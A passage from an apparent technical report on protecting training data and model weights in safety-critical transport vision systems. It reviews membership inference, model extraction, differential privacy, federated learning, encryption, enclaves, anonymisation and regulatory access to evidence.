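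Confidentiality is often a problem in space because useful technologies also have military uses. A camera system that guides a lander to a safe site resembles one that guides a missile to its target, so governments may control the lander system's software and sensor data.

Records of a model's weaknesses are hard to keep confidential because safety work depends on them. If a runway camera recognises vans by their yellow beacons, the engineers and the assessor need a report describing the fault, but the same report would help someone who wanted a vehicle to go undetected.

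### The legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video of identifiable people, even in public places. A company needs a lawful reason to collect the video, must limit its use to stated purposes and may keep no more than it needs. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it systematically monitors public areas on a large scale. EASA asks applicants to confirm that they comply with data protection law, for example by providing this assessment.

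A trained model may itself count as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, stated that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, including through queries, is insignificant. Experiments on leakage can therefore affect a model's legal status.

EU air operations rules require airlines to monitor flight data from their larger aeroplanes through non-punitive programmes that protect the sources of the data. Training a model to predict hard landings probably fits the purpose of these programmes, but using it to rank individual pilots probably does not.

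The EU's aviation rules on information security, known as Part-IS, require organisations to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. Regulation (EU) 2022/1645 has applied to design and production organisations, among others, since October 2025. Regulation (EU) 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic services.

EASA's Issue 02 adds three objectives for learned components. The applicant identifies the security risks to the system and its data sets, documents how it will reduce them, and verifies that the measures work. EASA lists three kinds of attack to consider:

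- **evasion**, in which small changes to an input cause a large error
- **poisoning**, in which someone alters data to change what the model learns
- **oracle attacks**, in which someone submits chosen inputs and studies the outputs

EASA warns that no known protection works in every case and that the security of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants such systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. EASA's objectives here cover only risks that affect safety, so a competitor's theft of the weights would matter mainly because it could make a later attack easier.

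For cars, UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and must manage the risks to each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes the extraction of proprietary software and unauthorised access to the owner's personal information. Engineers can use the method in ISO/SAE 21434 to rate each threat by its feasibility and its possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. If someone steals the weights of a pedestrian detector, the direct harm is financial, but the engineers should also rate the attacks that the thief could then design.

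The European rail specification CLC/TS 50701 adapts IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial cybersecurity. An international standard, IEC 63452, is intended to succeed CLC/TS 50701. Engineers divide the railway's systems into zones and give each zone a security level from 1 to 4, according to the skill and resources of the attackers it must resist. Data confidentiality is one of seven groups of requirements. Security levels are separate from safety integrity levels (SILs), so a system that stores cab video could need strong security even if it has no safety function.

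Export control can apply even if no equipment crosses a border. Under EU and US rules, sending a controlled file to another country can be an export. Under US rules, showing the file to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also be an export. A European lander project with an American sensor may therefore need a licence before all its engineers can see the sensor's data.

Finally, EU law protects the weights as a trade secret only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret.

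### Detecting a training record

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on flights with hard landings, detecting a flight in its training set would reveal that the crew had landed hard.

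The standard test is the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half with the record and half without it, and compares their confidence with the target's. LiRA first converts each confidence p into a score:

φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the shadow models trained with an image are typically 99% confident about it, a score of 4.6, and those trained without it are typically 90% confident, a score of 2.2. Suppose also that the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4.4 from the target model is then e^((2.2² − 0.2²)/2), or about 11, times as likely if the image was in its training set as if it wasn't.

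*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tests LiRA with 256 shadow models. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) studies how ordinary training methods affect the attack. The table shows the share of training images that the attack found when it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other images. Random guessing would find 0.1%.

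| Study | Images | Training method | Training images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Small photographs | No altered copies of the images | 19.56% |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Small photographs | Shifted, mirrored and otherwise altered copies | 0.18% |
| Jebreel and Sánchez | Small photographs | Basic | 10.27% |
| Jebreel and Sánchez | Small photographs | More measures against overfitting | 2.72% |
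| Jebreel and Sánchez | Small photographs | The same measures, starting from a pretrained network | 0.52% |
| Jebreel and Sánchez | Traffic signs | Basic | 0.27% |
| Jebreel and Sánchez | Traffic signs | Measures against overfitting and a pretrained network | 0.11% |

The altered copies also raised the accuracy of Rahmani and colleagues' model on new images from 77% to 89%. Developers who train a model to generalise well therefore also gain some confidentiality. Jebreel and Sánchez found that leakage closely followed the ratio of the average loss on test images to the average loss on training images. This ratio was 71 for the basic photograph model but only 1.37 for the basic traffic-sign model. A developer can calculate it without attacking the model.

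The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to transport, and it is reassuring. If an attacker had 100,000 candidate images, 10,000 of them from the training set, the attack would correctly flag about 27 and wrongly flag about 90 at the basic model's rates. This estimate favours the attacker because it assumes a threshold set with data from the target. For the photograph models, the records that LiRA flagged at the strictest thresholds also changed considerably between training runs.

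Traffic signs are an easy case, however, because a model can learn from thousands of nearly identical images without memorising any one of them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers a harder case, models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Developers often train these models with many passes over small data sets, and the models' outputs are connected sequences that give an attacker several related clues. A model trained on a few hundred flights could have the same weakness.

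Attacks are also improving. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report better results than earlier methods with less than 5% of the computation, by training a few models to imitate the target closely. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) improved detection by probing the internals of image classifiers, which requires access to the weights. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020) showed that object detectors can also be attacked, using only their outputs.

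A positive result from a membership test, which checks whether an image was in a model's training data, is still weak proof in a dispute. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes changes, invisible to people, that make a new image test as a training image. Someone could use such a change to support a false claim that a carmaker had trained on their photograph.

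### Reconstructing faces

A model can also reveal what its training data looked like. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested attacks that reconstruct faces from face-recognition networks. The attacker had the network's weights, plenty of computing power and other data. For one undefended network, a separate recognition program identified the reconstructed face as the right person 88% of the time.

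The attack recovers a likeness of a person, not an exact copy of a training photograph. It therefore threatens systems that tell individuals apart, such as one that checks which driver is in the cab. A pedestrian detector puts everyone in the single class "person", so the attack would probably produce a generic pedestrian, though it could reveal more if the training data contained few people.

Torp and colleagues also found that memorisation is a poor guide to this risk. When they shuffled the names in the training data, a network memorised almost every image, but the attack failed because the network had learned nothing general about each face. When they deleted nearly 98% of the pixels before training, the attack still produced the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. A company therefore can't assume that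 removing most of an image protects the person in it.

### Copying the model

An attacker can copy a model by submitting many inputs, recording the answers and training a new network on them. The copy has different weights but behaves similarly. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz reported making a reasonable imitation of a commercial image-recognition service for as little as $30. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes such copying as a step towards other attacks, because the attacker can look for inputs that fool the copy and then try them on the original.

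There is less evidence for vehicles. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the theft of a lane-detection model from a car's computer, but only as a hypothetical example.

Attackers who have the computer itself can do more. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on automated vehicles, describes Deep Theft, which infers a network's structure from a processor's power readings. Its developers reported a score of 99.75% for how well the inferred structure matched the true one. Another method, BarraCUDA, recovered weights from two small computers, the Jetson Nano and Orin, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. According to the survey, the two methods combined are worse than either alone, because knowing the likely structure leaves fewer possibilities to check. Blocking access to the power readings would not stop someone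 who can take measurements from the hardware.

### From the laboratory to a sealed computer

An attacker using LiRA can submit any image and see the model's confidence score. Outsiders testing the camera on a train can only put something in front of the lens and watch whether the train brakes, which gives a yes or no instead of a precise score. At one staged test a day, 10,000 queries would take 27 years, so copying or probing the model from outside is impractical.

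These limits don't apply to someone who owns the computer. An attacker who extracts the model's weights can run it privately and query it without limit. Anyone can buy a car or a scrapped part, and every car with the same software version has the same weights, so opening one could expose the whole fleet. Parts for trains and aircraft are harder to get, but they pass through repair shops and second-hand dealers. Nobody can open a spacecraft's computer in orbit, but its developers and suppliers keep copies of the model on the ground. Sealing the computer protects the model from outsiders, but not from a determined owner or an employee with access to the files.

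### Leaks through explanations

An explanation is meant to reveal how a model uses its inputs, which can conflict with keeping the model secret. Suppose the score in the earlier bearing alarm also included a constant, b:

score = 2 · temperature + vibration + b

An attacker who sees only the scores needs three well-chosen queries to work out the two weights and b. An explanation that shows how fast the score changes with each input gives both weights at once. With 1,000 inputs, the attacker would need either 1,001 scores or one score and one explanation. Explanations help the attacker less with a neural network, because each holds only near one input, but each can still contain far more information than a single score.

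Explanations can also reveal training data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews research in which explanations helped attackers infer whether a given input was in the training set (membership inference). One popular explanation method, LIME, approximates the model near an input with a simpler one. The simpler model differs depending on whether that input was in the training set, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Attackers also had more success when they saw the sets of possible answers that conformal prediction produces. The review does not give the size of either effect, so it establishes that the conflict exists but not how serious it is.

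Some explanations reveal training data without any attack. For example, an explanation may consist of the images that most strongly activate part of a network, and these may come from the training set. The developer's own engineers already have those images, so the problem arises when explanations leave the company.

### Leaks from robust training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to give the same answer after any small change to a training image. This can give each image more influence on the network and so make it easier to detect that the image was used in training.

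Cresswell cites a study by Song and colleagues that tested six defences against adversarial examples, all of which made membership inference more successful. Song and colleagues measured the gap between the share of training images that an attack correctly flagged as training data and the share of other images that it wrongly flagged. The defences made this gap up to 4.5 times as large. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that defences with a mathematical guarantee of robustness have the same problem.

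A later paper, *DeMem* (2024), presents a training method that reportedly lowered this membership leakage and kept the network robust in tests on small photographs. LiRA's results suggest that much of the leakage comes from overfitting, which developers can limit in other ways.

Torp and colleagues found a related conflict between preventing face reconstruction and resisting adversarial attacks. In their main comparison, faces reconstructed from an undefended network showed the right person 88% of the time, and the network correctly classified 90% of images with very small adversarial changes. One privacy defence cut the reconstruction rate to 19% but also cut accuracy on the altered images to zero. Across the defences meant to reduce the private information in a network, each percentage-point drop in the reconstruction rate came with a loss of 0.3 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack,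 depending on the size of the changes.

These changes were extremely small. In a more common test, which allows changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel, every network scored zero, with or without a privacy defence. The figures therefore compare only fragile networks, and they do not show how a privacy defence would affect a detector's performance in fog or with a dirty lens. Defences that obstruct the attacker's search did not show the same trade-off.

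## Techniques that protect data and models, and their cost to safety

Developers can limit what a trained model reveals by changing the training method, the images, or the computer that does the calculations, but each change can weaken the safety evidence. Differential privacy conflicts most sharply with safety because it limits what a model can learn from a record that appears only once, whether that record shows a passer-by or a rare hazard.

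### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the trained model. Training must include some randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

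Here ε (epsilon) limits how far the record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, the record can change a probability by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). Someone who was 50% sure that an image was in the training set could become at most 73% sure after studying the model. *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024) cites guidance that an ε of up to 1 gives strong protection, up to 10 is a reasonable compromise, and above 10 gives a weak formal guarantee or none.

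The standard method of private training, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out, changes each training step as follows:

1. The computer picks a random batch of images.
2. For each image separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes with each weight.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the computer shrinks it to C.
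4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights accordingly.

Clipping limits how much any one image can change the model in a single step, and the noise obscures the influence that remains. Each step adds to the privacy loss ε, so developers have to stop training when it reaches their privacy budget. Computing a separate gradient for each image also slows training. On a set of nature photographs, 30 passes through the data took Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov about four days, compared with eight hours for ordinary training.

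Private training has one benefit for safety evidence. A model that depends little on any one image cannot do much better on its training images than on new ones. When δ = 0, the expected gap between the two error rates is at most e^ε − 1. This limit is 1% at ε = 0.01 but more than 100% at ε = 1, so it rarely helps an applicant who needs a generalisation bound.

### A hazard that appears only once

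Suppose a single image in the training data for a train's obstacle detector shows an overturned trailer. If differentially private training without that image had a 1% chance of producing a network that detects overturned trailers, adding the image could raise the chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, ignoring δ. The guarantee limits what the network can learn from this image just as it would for an image of a face. An ordinary network might not learn from one image either, but its developers could show it the image more often. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that simple oversampling of this kind breaks the calculation behind the privacy guarantee.

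If k images show the hazard, the maximum factor rises to e^(kε), by the group privacy rule in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024). With four images, the maximum factor is about 55, so the chance of learning to detect the trailer could rise from 1% to at most 55%, but a real network may need hundreds of images.

The same rule weakens the protection of people who appear in many images. A camera that takes ten images a second records a passer-by 50 times in five seconds. An ε of 1 per image then becomes an ε of 50 for that person, which is practically no protection. Developers therefore have to decide what the guarantee should protect, a choice that *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls extremely important and dependent on the application.

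| Protected unit | What the guarantee covers | Effect on rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Image | One image | The network can learn from many images of one event, but a person in many images has little protection |
| Drive | Everything recorded on one drive | The hazard has to appear on several drives, however many images each provides |
| Person | Every image of one person | The network has to see many different wheelchair users to learn to detect them |
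| Patch | A small area of one image, such as a number plate | The guarantee does not cover a hazard larger than the patch, but clipping and noise still affect it |

Developers could protect the passer-by by setting ε to 0.02 for each of the 50 images. According to *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021), this simple approach adds so much noise that it significantly harms performance. Developers could also keep only a few images of each person, but this would discard most of the views in which the person is partly hidden or badly lit.

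*Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) protects only a patch of each image, such as a number plate. Developers often train image networks on random sections of each picture, and a section that misses the number plate reveals nothing about it. With sections of 505 by 505 pixels from street images of 2,048 by 1,024, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels appears in at most a third of the sections. Training therefore needs less noise to achieve the same ε.

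At an ε of about 5, this improved the average overlap between predicted and true areas by up to 81% for one network and 330% for another. Overlap cannot exceed 100%, so the second network's overlap must have been below 24% with ordinary private training, and much of the gain reflects that low baseline.

The guarantee overstates the protection if the patch is smaller than what it needs to protect. In the train camera described earlier, with 1,920 pixels across 30 degrees, a face 16 centimetres wide is more than ten pixels wide at distances below about 57 metres. The guarantee also covers a patch in only one image, so a person who appears in 50 images has much weaker protection.

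### Measured losses on rare classes

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a network that reads handwritten digits to test the effect on rare examples. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept all the images of the other digits.

| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 2 (common) | Accuracy on the digit 8 (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private, ε = 6.23 | 98% | 77% |

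Private training doubled the error rate on the common digit and made it nearly eight times as high on the rare one. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the rare digit, 8, had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were shorter than 3. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 removed most of this difference. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on the rare digit to 93%. Adding noise reduced it further because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s.

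This loss would barely change the overall accuracy figure, as with the detector that missed obstacles in snow, so a developer who uses private training needs separate test results for each rare hazard.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. In *Activity Recognition on Avatar-Anonymized Datasets with Masked Differential Privacy* (2024), a privately trained model with an ε of 5 did not recognise some rare household activities at all, such as using a stove. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on common classes and 68 on a rare one, but that minority groups did not always lose more accuracy in two other data sets. Size may also matter. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026) reports that small or irregular areas in medical images are more sensitive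 to the noise. Distant obstacles also look small in images, so they may be affected too, although medical scans are only loosely comparable.

Rare records do not necessarily get better protection in return. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that the examples a model fits worst also tend to have the weakest individual protection. Cresswell reports that privately trained models also tend to be less resistant to adversarial examples, so private training may require new robustness tests.

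One remedy is to pick rare examples more often and account for this in the privacy calculation. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that this narrowed the gap between groups but lowered overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points on photographs of celebrities.

Many hazards do not involve a private person, so transport developers can also stage them. Engineers can record a trailer or a dummy on a test track and train a model on the images without adding noise, which uses none of the privacy budget. They would then need evidence that the staged scenes resemble real ones. Staging covers only hazards that someone has thought of, whereas recordings from service also contain unexpected ones.

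### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several companies train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each trains it on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages the changes:

new model = G + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

G is the current model, Lᵢ is participant i's version, n is the number of participants, and η sets the step size. If three railways change a weight of 0.50 to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.44, the average change is +0.01, so with η = 1 the new weight is 0.51. The third railway lowered the weight, perhaps because only its lines get heavy snow, but the other two railways' increases were larger in total.

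Keeping the images at each railway does not fully protect them. Chen and colleagues note that a malicious server can use the participants' updates to reconstruct training data or infer whether a given image was in it, and that every participant receives the model. The server can clip each update and add noise, which extends differential privacy from single records to each participant's whole dataset. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that each want all their patients protected as a group. This choice would be risky for railways, because if only one of them runs through mountains, the guarantee would limit what the model learns about rockfalls from that railway's entire archive.

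Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested private training on a language model, with 80,000 internet users as participants. It took 2,000 to 3,000 rounds to reach about the accuracy that ordinary federated training reached in 1,000, and it favoured common words. Predicting words is very different from detecting obstacles, so the experiment is better evidence of the bias towards common cases than of how much extra training a railway would probably need.

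Federated learning also makes it harder to audit the data. An assessor who has to check the labels and the coverage of the operational design domain would normally inspect one collection of images. With ten railways, the assessor could do the following:

- **Coverage:** Each railway reports how many obstacles it has in each condition, such as snow at night. The assessor adds up the counts without seeing an image.
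- **Labels:** All the railways follow the same written rules, and the assessor checks a random sample at each site. By the 3/n rule, 300 labels without an error support an error rate below 1% at that railway, so the group needs 3,000 checks.
- **Performance:** Each railway tests the model on its own images and reports the errors by condition. The assessor combines them using each condition's share of real operation.

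These checks would miss some problems. Two railways might have filmed the same maintenance vehicle, and if one used its footage for training and the other for testing, the test would not be independent. Counts also cannot show that the data lacks a condition if nobody put that condition on the list. And if a railway later deletes its footage, engineers can no longer reproduce the training, which EASA expects them to be able to do.

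A program could inspect the data inside protected hardware and report only the results. Chen and colleagues cite work indicating that such checks can be efficient. The assessor would still have to decide in advance what the program should look for.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A railway could send encrypted images to a supplier, whose server would run its neural network on them and return an encrypted result that only the railway could read. This would hide the images from the supplier without giving the railway the network's weights. Secure multi-party computation gives similar protection by splitting each number into random-looking shares on different computers, which exchange messages as they calculate.

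Both methods handle additions and multiplications much more easily than comparisons. This is a problem for a ReLU, which has to determine whether a number is negative before it turns it into zero. Developers often replace it with a polynomial, a formula that contains only additions and multiplications. Between −1 and 1, a good simple substitute is

0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²

| Input x | ReLU | Polynomial |
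|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 9.3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 14.3 |

The substitute works well in its intended range but fails badly outside it. An unfamiliar object can push values inside the network beyond the range seen in training, so the encrypted version may fail on the same images that were already the most dangerous.

Test results for the original network therefore do not automatically apply to the encrypted one. Developers can train and test the network with the polynomial in place, and they can set limits on every intermediate result, as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter weight estimator. A more complicated polynomial covers a wider range but takes longer to calculate.

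Speed is the larger obstacle in a moving vehicle. CryptoNets, an early system from 2016, took about 250 seconds to classify a batch of encrypted handwritten digits. A car at 130 km/h would travel 9 kilometres in that time. Later systems are much faster, but a detector that processes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds for each. If the unencrypted network needs 10 milliseconds, encryption can make it at most ten times slower, including any time spent sending data to a server. Chen and colleagues consider both methods suitable only for small data sets and models. The methods are a better fit for tasks that can wait, such as analysing wheel defects overnight, than for braking.

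An alternative that needs fewer resources is to add random noise to the data before sending them to the server. *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference* (2021) tested this on traffic signs. The network was essentially useless until ε exceeded 10, and the study recommends values such as 100 to 200. At those values the noise still protected against the reconstruction attack in the experiment, but the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

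### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that hides the code and data inside it from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. A neural network inside an enclave runs on ordinary numbers, so its activation functions don't need to be approximated.

The owner of the weights needs proof that the right program is in the enclave before handing over the key to decrypt them. This proof, called attestation, works as follows:

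1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
4. If they match, the owner sends the decryption key to the enclave.

Attestation could also support the safety case by showing that a train is running exactly the software version that engineers tested, but it cannot show that this version performs well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to stop at stop signs. A certificate can confirm that an approved program calculated the output from a given input, but the program may still fail to recognise the sign.

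Attestation also has technical gaps. According to Chen and colleagues, the enclaves that cloud companies offer mainly check the initial contents of memory and can miss important parts of the operating system. Their system adds checks for these parts but does not address attacks that use timing or measurements of physical signals such as electromagnetic emissions, so an enclave gives less protection in a car that an attacker owns than in a server in a guarded building.

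Isolating the training code from the rest of Chen and colleagues' system added only 3.6% to the time taken to train one model. That was in cloud training, where an occasional delay does no harm, but a braking system has to meet its deadline every time. If a network needs up to 97 milliseconds and its limit is 100, a constant 3.6% overhead would take it to 100.5. Encrypting memory and moving data in and out of the enclave may also cause irregular delays, so engineers would have to repeat the timing analysis with the enclave switched on.

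Enclaves can also obstruct fault monitoring. For example, a model-scope monitor outside the enclave cannot read the network's internal values. Engineers could put the monitor inside, but a fault in the enclave could then disable both the monitor and the network, and the ECSS handbook advises suppliers to separate the two where possible. After an accident, investigators would need a key to any encrypted records, so the manufacturer has to ensure the key outlasts the vehicle.

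### Anonymised and synthetic images

The simplest protection is to remove faces and number plates from images before training. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained networks on altered street images and tested them on the originals. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding and outlining people on two public data sets.

| Change to the training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
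|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Blurred bodies | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Bodies replaced with generated people | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces had almost no effect on detection performance. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) also reports no statistically significant loss on pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles for two detectors trained on images with blurred or replaced faces. Blurring whole bodies severely reduced performance, probably because the networks had learned to detect blurs.

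The reassuring result for faces is limited because the software that Hukkelås and Lindseth used found a face on only 25% of the people in Cityscapes and 7% of those in BDD100K, so most of the training examples did not change. In a general photo collection, where it found a face on 64% of people, blurring faces cut the score for detecting people from 55.7 to 50.3, while replacing them with generated ones cut it by 1.4 points. Pedestrians who are close to a car and facing it look more like the people in that collection, so developers should report results for these pedestrians separately.

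The tests also require original, unblurred images, because cameras in service record sharp faces and a test on blurred ones would not reveal that a network relies on the blur. A company that deletes every original to protect privacy therefore loses some of its best safety evidence. It could instead keep a small test set under strict access control, or film people who have agreed to take part.

Anonymisation also misses some people. The tool in Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, covered 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of number plates in a public set of driving images. Another tool, UrbanAnonymizer, covered 82.1% and 87.9%. Even at the better rate, 22,000 of every million faces would remain exposed. The new tool takes about three seconds per image, so an hour of video at ten images a second needs 30 hours of processing. Replacing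 the blurred heads with generated ones raises this to 70 hours.

The generated heads preserve more information about posture than blurring does, which can help a network predict whether someone is about to step into the road. On the team's recordings, a score for locating body points such as the nose and shoulders was 79.6 with generated heads and 54.1 with blurring. The score measures agreement with a model's output on the original images, and that output may be wrong.

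Blurring can also be too weak to hide a person's identity. When Buettner and colleagues blurred faces only lightly, a recognition program that had the originals still matched about half of them. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on programs that recognise the same person in different images, since clothing and body shape remain visible. Face blurring reduces safety little, partly because it removes so little information. Replacing the whole body protects people better but lowered performance by 15 to 19 points in the street tests.

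Engineers can create fully synthetic scenes without filming anyone, and can include as many examples of a hazard, such as an overturned trailer, as they need. The safety case must then show that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. Scenes from a hand-built simulator contain no personal data, but a generator trained on real recordings can, like any other model, leak personal data from those recordings. Differentially private training can limit that leakage, but *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) found that it made synthetic records of people's movements too inaccurate for most uses.

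### Costs compared

The measured costs below come from different tasks, so they do not rank the techniques.

| Technique | What it protects | Measured cost | Safety evidence affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Training records | Accuracy on a rare digit fell from 97% to 77% | Tests on rare hazards; robustness tests |
| Federated learning | Each company's data, though updates can leak | Two to three times as many rounds when combined with differential privacy | Audits of labels and coverage; independence of the test data |
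| Encrypted computation | Images and weights during use | About 250 seconds for a batch of digits in 2016 | Tests of the original network; proof that it meets deadlines |
| Hardware enclave | Weights, code and data during use | 3.6% more time for cloud training | Timing analysis; fault monitoring |
| Blurred faces | Faces, but not clothing or body shape | 0.1 to 0.3 points on street images; 5.4 where most faces were visible | Tests that need original images |
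| Generated bodies | Most of a person's appearance | 15 to 19 points on street images | Detection of people in general |
| Synthetic scenes | People who would otherwise be filmed | Large loss of accuracy for movement records made with differential privacy | Proof that the data represent real operation |

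## Showing safety evidence without disclosing secrets

Suppose a supplier sells a sealed module with a camera and a trained network. The module detects pedestrians and reports their positions to the vehicle's main computer. A bus maker, the integrator, fits the module to a driverless bus, and an authority decides whether the bus may carry passengers. If the bus hits someone, the public will want to know why. Each of these groups needs evidence that someone else would prefer to keep confidential.

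| Who | What they need | What they are usually refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bus maker | The module's limits, its miss rate in each condition and notice of every update | The weights, the training images and the list of failed tests |
| Authority or its assessor | The whole safety argument and enough records to check it | Copies of the most sensitive files, which it may have to read at the supplier's offices |
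| Public | The reasons for believing the bus is safe enough, and the cause of any collision | Most test results and the safety case behind them |
| Supplier | Video of the module's mistakes in service | Footage that shows passengers or other people |

### Assumptions that travel with the module

The supplier develops the module before it knows which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a context, such as a mounting height and a top speed, and lists its assumptions in a safety manual. The integrator then checks each one against the real vehicle. Similarly, the safety case for a generic railway product lists conditions that anyone who uses the product must meet.

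A mismatch can be dangerous even if the module works exactly as it did in the supplier's tests. Suppose the camera's view extends to 15 degrees below the horizontal, and the supplier tested it on cars, mounted 1.4 metres above the road. A child 1.1 metres tall is out of view only within about 1.1 metres of the camera. On the bus, the camera is 2.8 metres up and that distance grows to 6.3 metres, so the bus needs another sensor to cover the area.

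The bus maker can find this problem with a tape measure, but some assumptions are hidden in the training data. If every training image was taken from car height, the network may be worse at recognising people from above. The bus maker cannot see the images, and the supplier, who can, may not know about the bus. The bus maker can test the mounted module without opening it, but needs the supplier's help to find out why the module fails.

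Secrecy also affects the chips inside the module. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) argues that non-disclosure agreements on Arm processor designs limit independent verification, and favours the open RISC-V design. It offers no experiments to support this, and carmakers have long used Arm-based processors in safety-critical systems, so the agreements have not prevented certification. The paper also argues that software updates need new evidence. This is more relevant to the bus, because the supplier and the bus maker will have to keep exchanging information for as long as the bus is in service.

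### What authorities may inspect

Under the EU's rules on aircraft design, an applicant must give EASA access to its documents, records and data, and arrange the same access at its suppliers. For road vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 gives approval authorities and their technical services access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary. The supplier of the bus module therefore cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold these from the authority.

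A manufacturer can often keep confidential safety files on its own premises. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer gives the authority a formal documentation package but keeps its most confidential analyses and opens them for inspection, for example at its engineering offices. This lowers the risk of a leak but makes it harder for the authority to return to the evidence later.

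Officials given this access have a duty of secrecy. The EU treaties forbid EU staff to disclose business secrets, even after they leave their jobs, and the bodies that assess trains against EU requirements have a similar duty. Anyone can request documents that EASA holds, but the agency must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

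The AI Act sets out the same exchange in more detail. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems. The authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. Neither article applies directly to the bus module, because vehicle approval law covers it, but both apply to safety components in road traffic management.

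In the United States, the FAA examines an aircraft maker's documents before approval, but the road safety regulator NHTSA usually sees a carmaker's documents only when it investigates. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public disclosure. NHTSA's crash reporting order has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Outside researchers need these details. The insurance institute's study of Waymo, for example, depended on crash descriptions.

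An authority's legal powers help only if it can understand the evidence it sees. EASA advises aviation authorities to work out what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may require independent assessment.

### Disputes over trade secrets

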